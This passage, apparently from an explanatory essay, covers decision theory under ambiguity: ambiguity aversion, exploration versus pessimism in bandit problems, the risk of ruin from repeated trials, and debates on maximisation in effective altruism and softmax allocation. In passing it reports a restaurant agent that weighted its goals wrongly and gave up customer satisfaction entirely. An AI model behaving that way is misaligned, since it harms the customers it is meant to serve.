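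Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency may be limiting, but defend it partly because a theory without it needs a further assumption about how the agent's present and future selves settle their conflict. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that a set of distributions may meet their condition, rectangularity, when news arrives in one order but not in another. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) extends the condition to rules that don't use sets of distributions.

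Multiplier preferences with one belief distribution and a fixed θ avoid the problem when all the payoffs come at the end, because they lead to the same choices as a more cautious utility function. They also rule out the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urns, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument doesn't apply to them. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the theories of ambiguity aversion fail to make Ellsberg's choices rational, but argues that a robust choice properly depends on its context and may break the usual consistency conditions.

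### What a cautious agent never learns

A pessimistic agent can miss out on more when it faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the grower's usual variety is worth 1 a season, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1.6. One season's planting would show which. Over ten seasons, the usual variety earns 10. If she tries the new one first and keeps it only if it is good, she earns on average 0.8 in the first season and 1.3 in each later one, for a total of 12.5. A grower who judges by the worst case never plants the new variety, because a trial could leave her with 9 instead of 10, and so she never finds out what it is worth.

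Computer scientists call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A common type of bandit algorithm estimates each option's average payoff, adds a bonus that is larger for more uncertain options, and takes the option with the highest total. This is the reverse of pessimism. When the algorithm overrates an option, it tries the option, gets poor results and lowers its estimate. The bonus guards against the opposite mistake, which can last forever because the algorithm may never try an option it underrates.

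Offline methods penalise uncertainty instead, because their agents can't correct mistakes through experience. Optimism works only if the agent sees the results of its choices, has enough later choices to benefit from them, and can recover from a bad one. If trying the new variety also had a chance r of causing a blight that ended the grower's farming before she earned anything, the trial would be worth 12.5 × (1 − r), and she should try it only if r is below 20%. If the blight also did 200 units of damage to her neighbours' farms, the limit would fall to about 1.2%.

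Risks of this kind also accumulate. Twenty independent trials, each with a 1% chance of ruin, together carry an 18% chance of ruin. A small trial can keep most of the benefit of exploring while putting much less at risk. The grower might plant one row of the new variety and the usual variety everywhere else, although this won't help if a blight can spread from one row as easily as from a whole field.

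A rule that blocks too much may also fail because people stop following it. Gillen worried that designers would bypass a method that makes their systems less capable. Suppose a strict planting rule would prevent 90% of the expected damage if every grower followed it, but half of them ignore it. If the damage is spread evenly among the growers, the strict rule prevents only 45%, which is less than a looser rule that prevents 60% and that all of them follow. Whoever sets the level of caution therefore needs to know how people will respond to it, which isn't part of the mathematics.

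### Advice for people

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) applies the case for restraint to how people should live, focusing on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Maximising anything means putting everything else aside for it, which Karnofsky calls a terrible idea for anyone who isn't really sure they have the right goal. Effective altruists can't define or measure "good" and disagree deeply about it, for instance about whether a future with more people is better or worse. Karnofsky thinks most of them avoid trouble through ordinary moderation, which doesn't come from the movement's core ideas.

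Karnofsky mostly agrees that being honest, keeping promises and being a good friend usually help with any goal, which would give a correct maximiser reason to do all three. But he doubts that this argument is convincing enough to keep a whole movement honest. If even a fifth of its members decided that their goal justified deception, the movement would become noticeably untrustworthy. The other members might then find honesty less worthwhile, so spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve.

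The formal arguments support this part of the warning. Someone who expects others to misjudge a goal can get better results by asking them to hold back, as the seed cooperative did with its rules for overconfident growers. Cross and colleagues' restaurant agent weighted the right things in the wrong proportions and gave up customer satisfaction entirely, which is close to what Karnofsky fears from one-sided goals.

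The arguments don't show how much moderation people need. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay thinks the stronger pressures, such as the wish to be liked, a conventional upbringing and the fear of seeming weird, already push people towards moderation. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, thinks the effective altruism community has instead gone too far towards maximising and has done substantial damage. Moderation also treats ordinary morality as the reference policy, and ordinary morality can be wrong. In a slave-owning society, for example, staying close to familiar behaviour meant going along with slavery.

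Another piece of advice is to stop optimising early when one's purpose is unclear. The first options that come to mind are often common because they have worked well for many people, and a long search tends to lead to options without that record. The advice is sound if the search leads to unfamiliar options or uses a poor measure of success, but weak for someone comparing well-tested options, because her extra effort mainly reduces error. Someone unsure of her purpose may also gain more by using the time to work out what she wants.

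In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor called Gavin proposes spreading effort across options instead of giving everything to the top one. The method is called *softmax*, and it gives option i, with estimated value v<sub>i</sub>, the probability

exp(v<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ exp(v<sub>j</sub>/T),

where the sum covers all the options and T, the *temperature*, controls how widely the choices spread. Someone choosing a restaurant this way might go to the best one 70% of the time, the second best 20% and the third 5%. Gavin suggests starting with a high temperature and lowering it as one learns. He expects this to encourage exploration and to reduce costly switching between causes whose estimated values are nearly equal.

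Softmax with temperature T gives the same policy as a KL penalty of strength T with a reference policy that gives every listed option equal probability. The result therefore depends on how the options are listed. With three options worth 3, 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the best one gets a probability of 67%. If the list includes ten versions of the worst option, that falls to 37%, although no option's value has changed. Softmax also explores less efficiently than a bandit algorithm with an uncertainty bonus, because it keeps choosing options that the agent already knows are mediocre.

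The best support for softmax comes from diminishing returns. Suppose 100 people can work on two causes, and x people achieve 10√x on the first or 8√x on the second. If everyone joins the first, they achieve 100. If 61 join the first and 39 the second, they achieve about 128. But a maximiser choosing for the whole group would pick the same split, without randomness or doubt about the estimates. Gavin accepts that perfectly coordinated maximisers could get all the benefits of softmax, but defends the method on the grounds that real people can't do the calculation. Someone who takes the second-ranked job because the first already has plenty of applicants may still be maximising, with a better estimate of what one more person would add.
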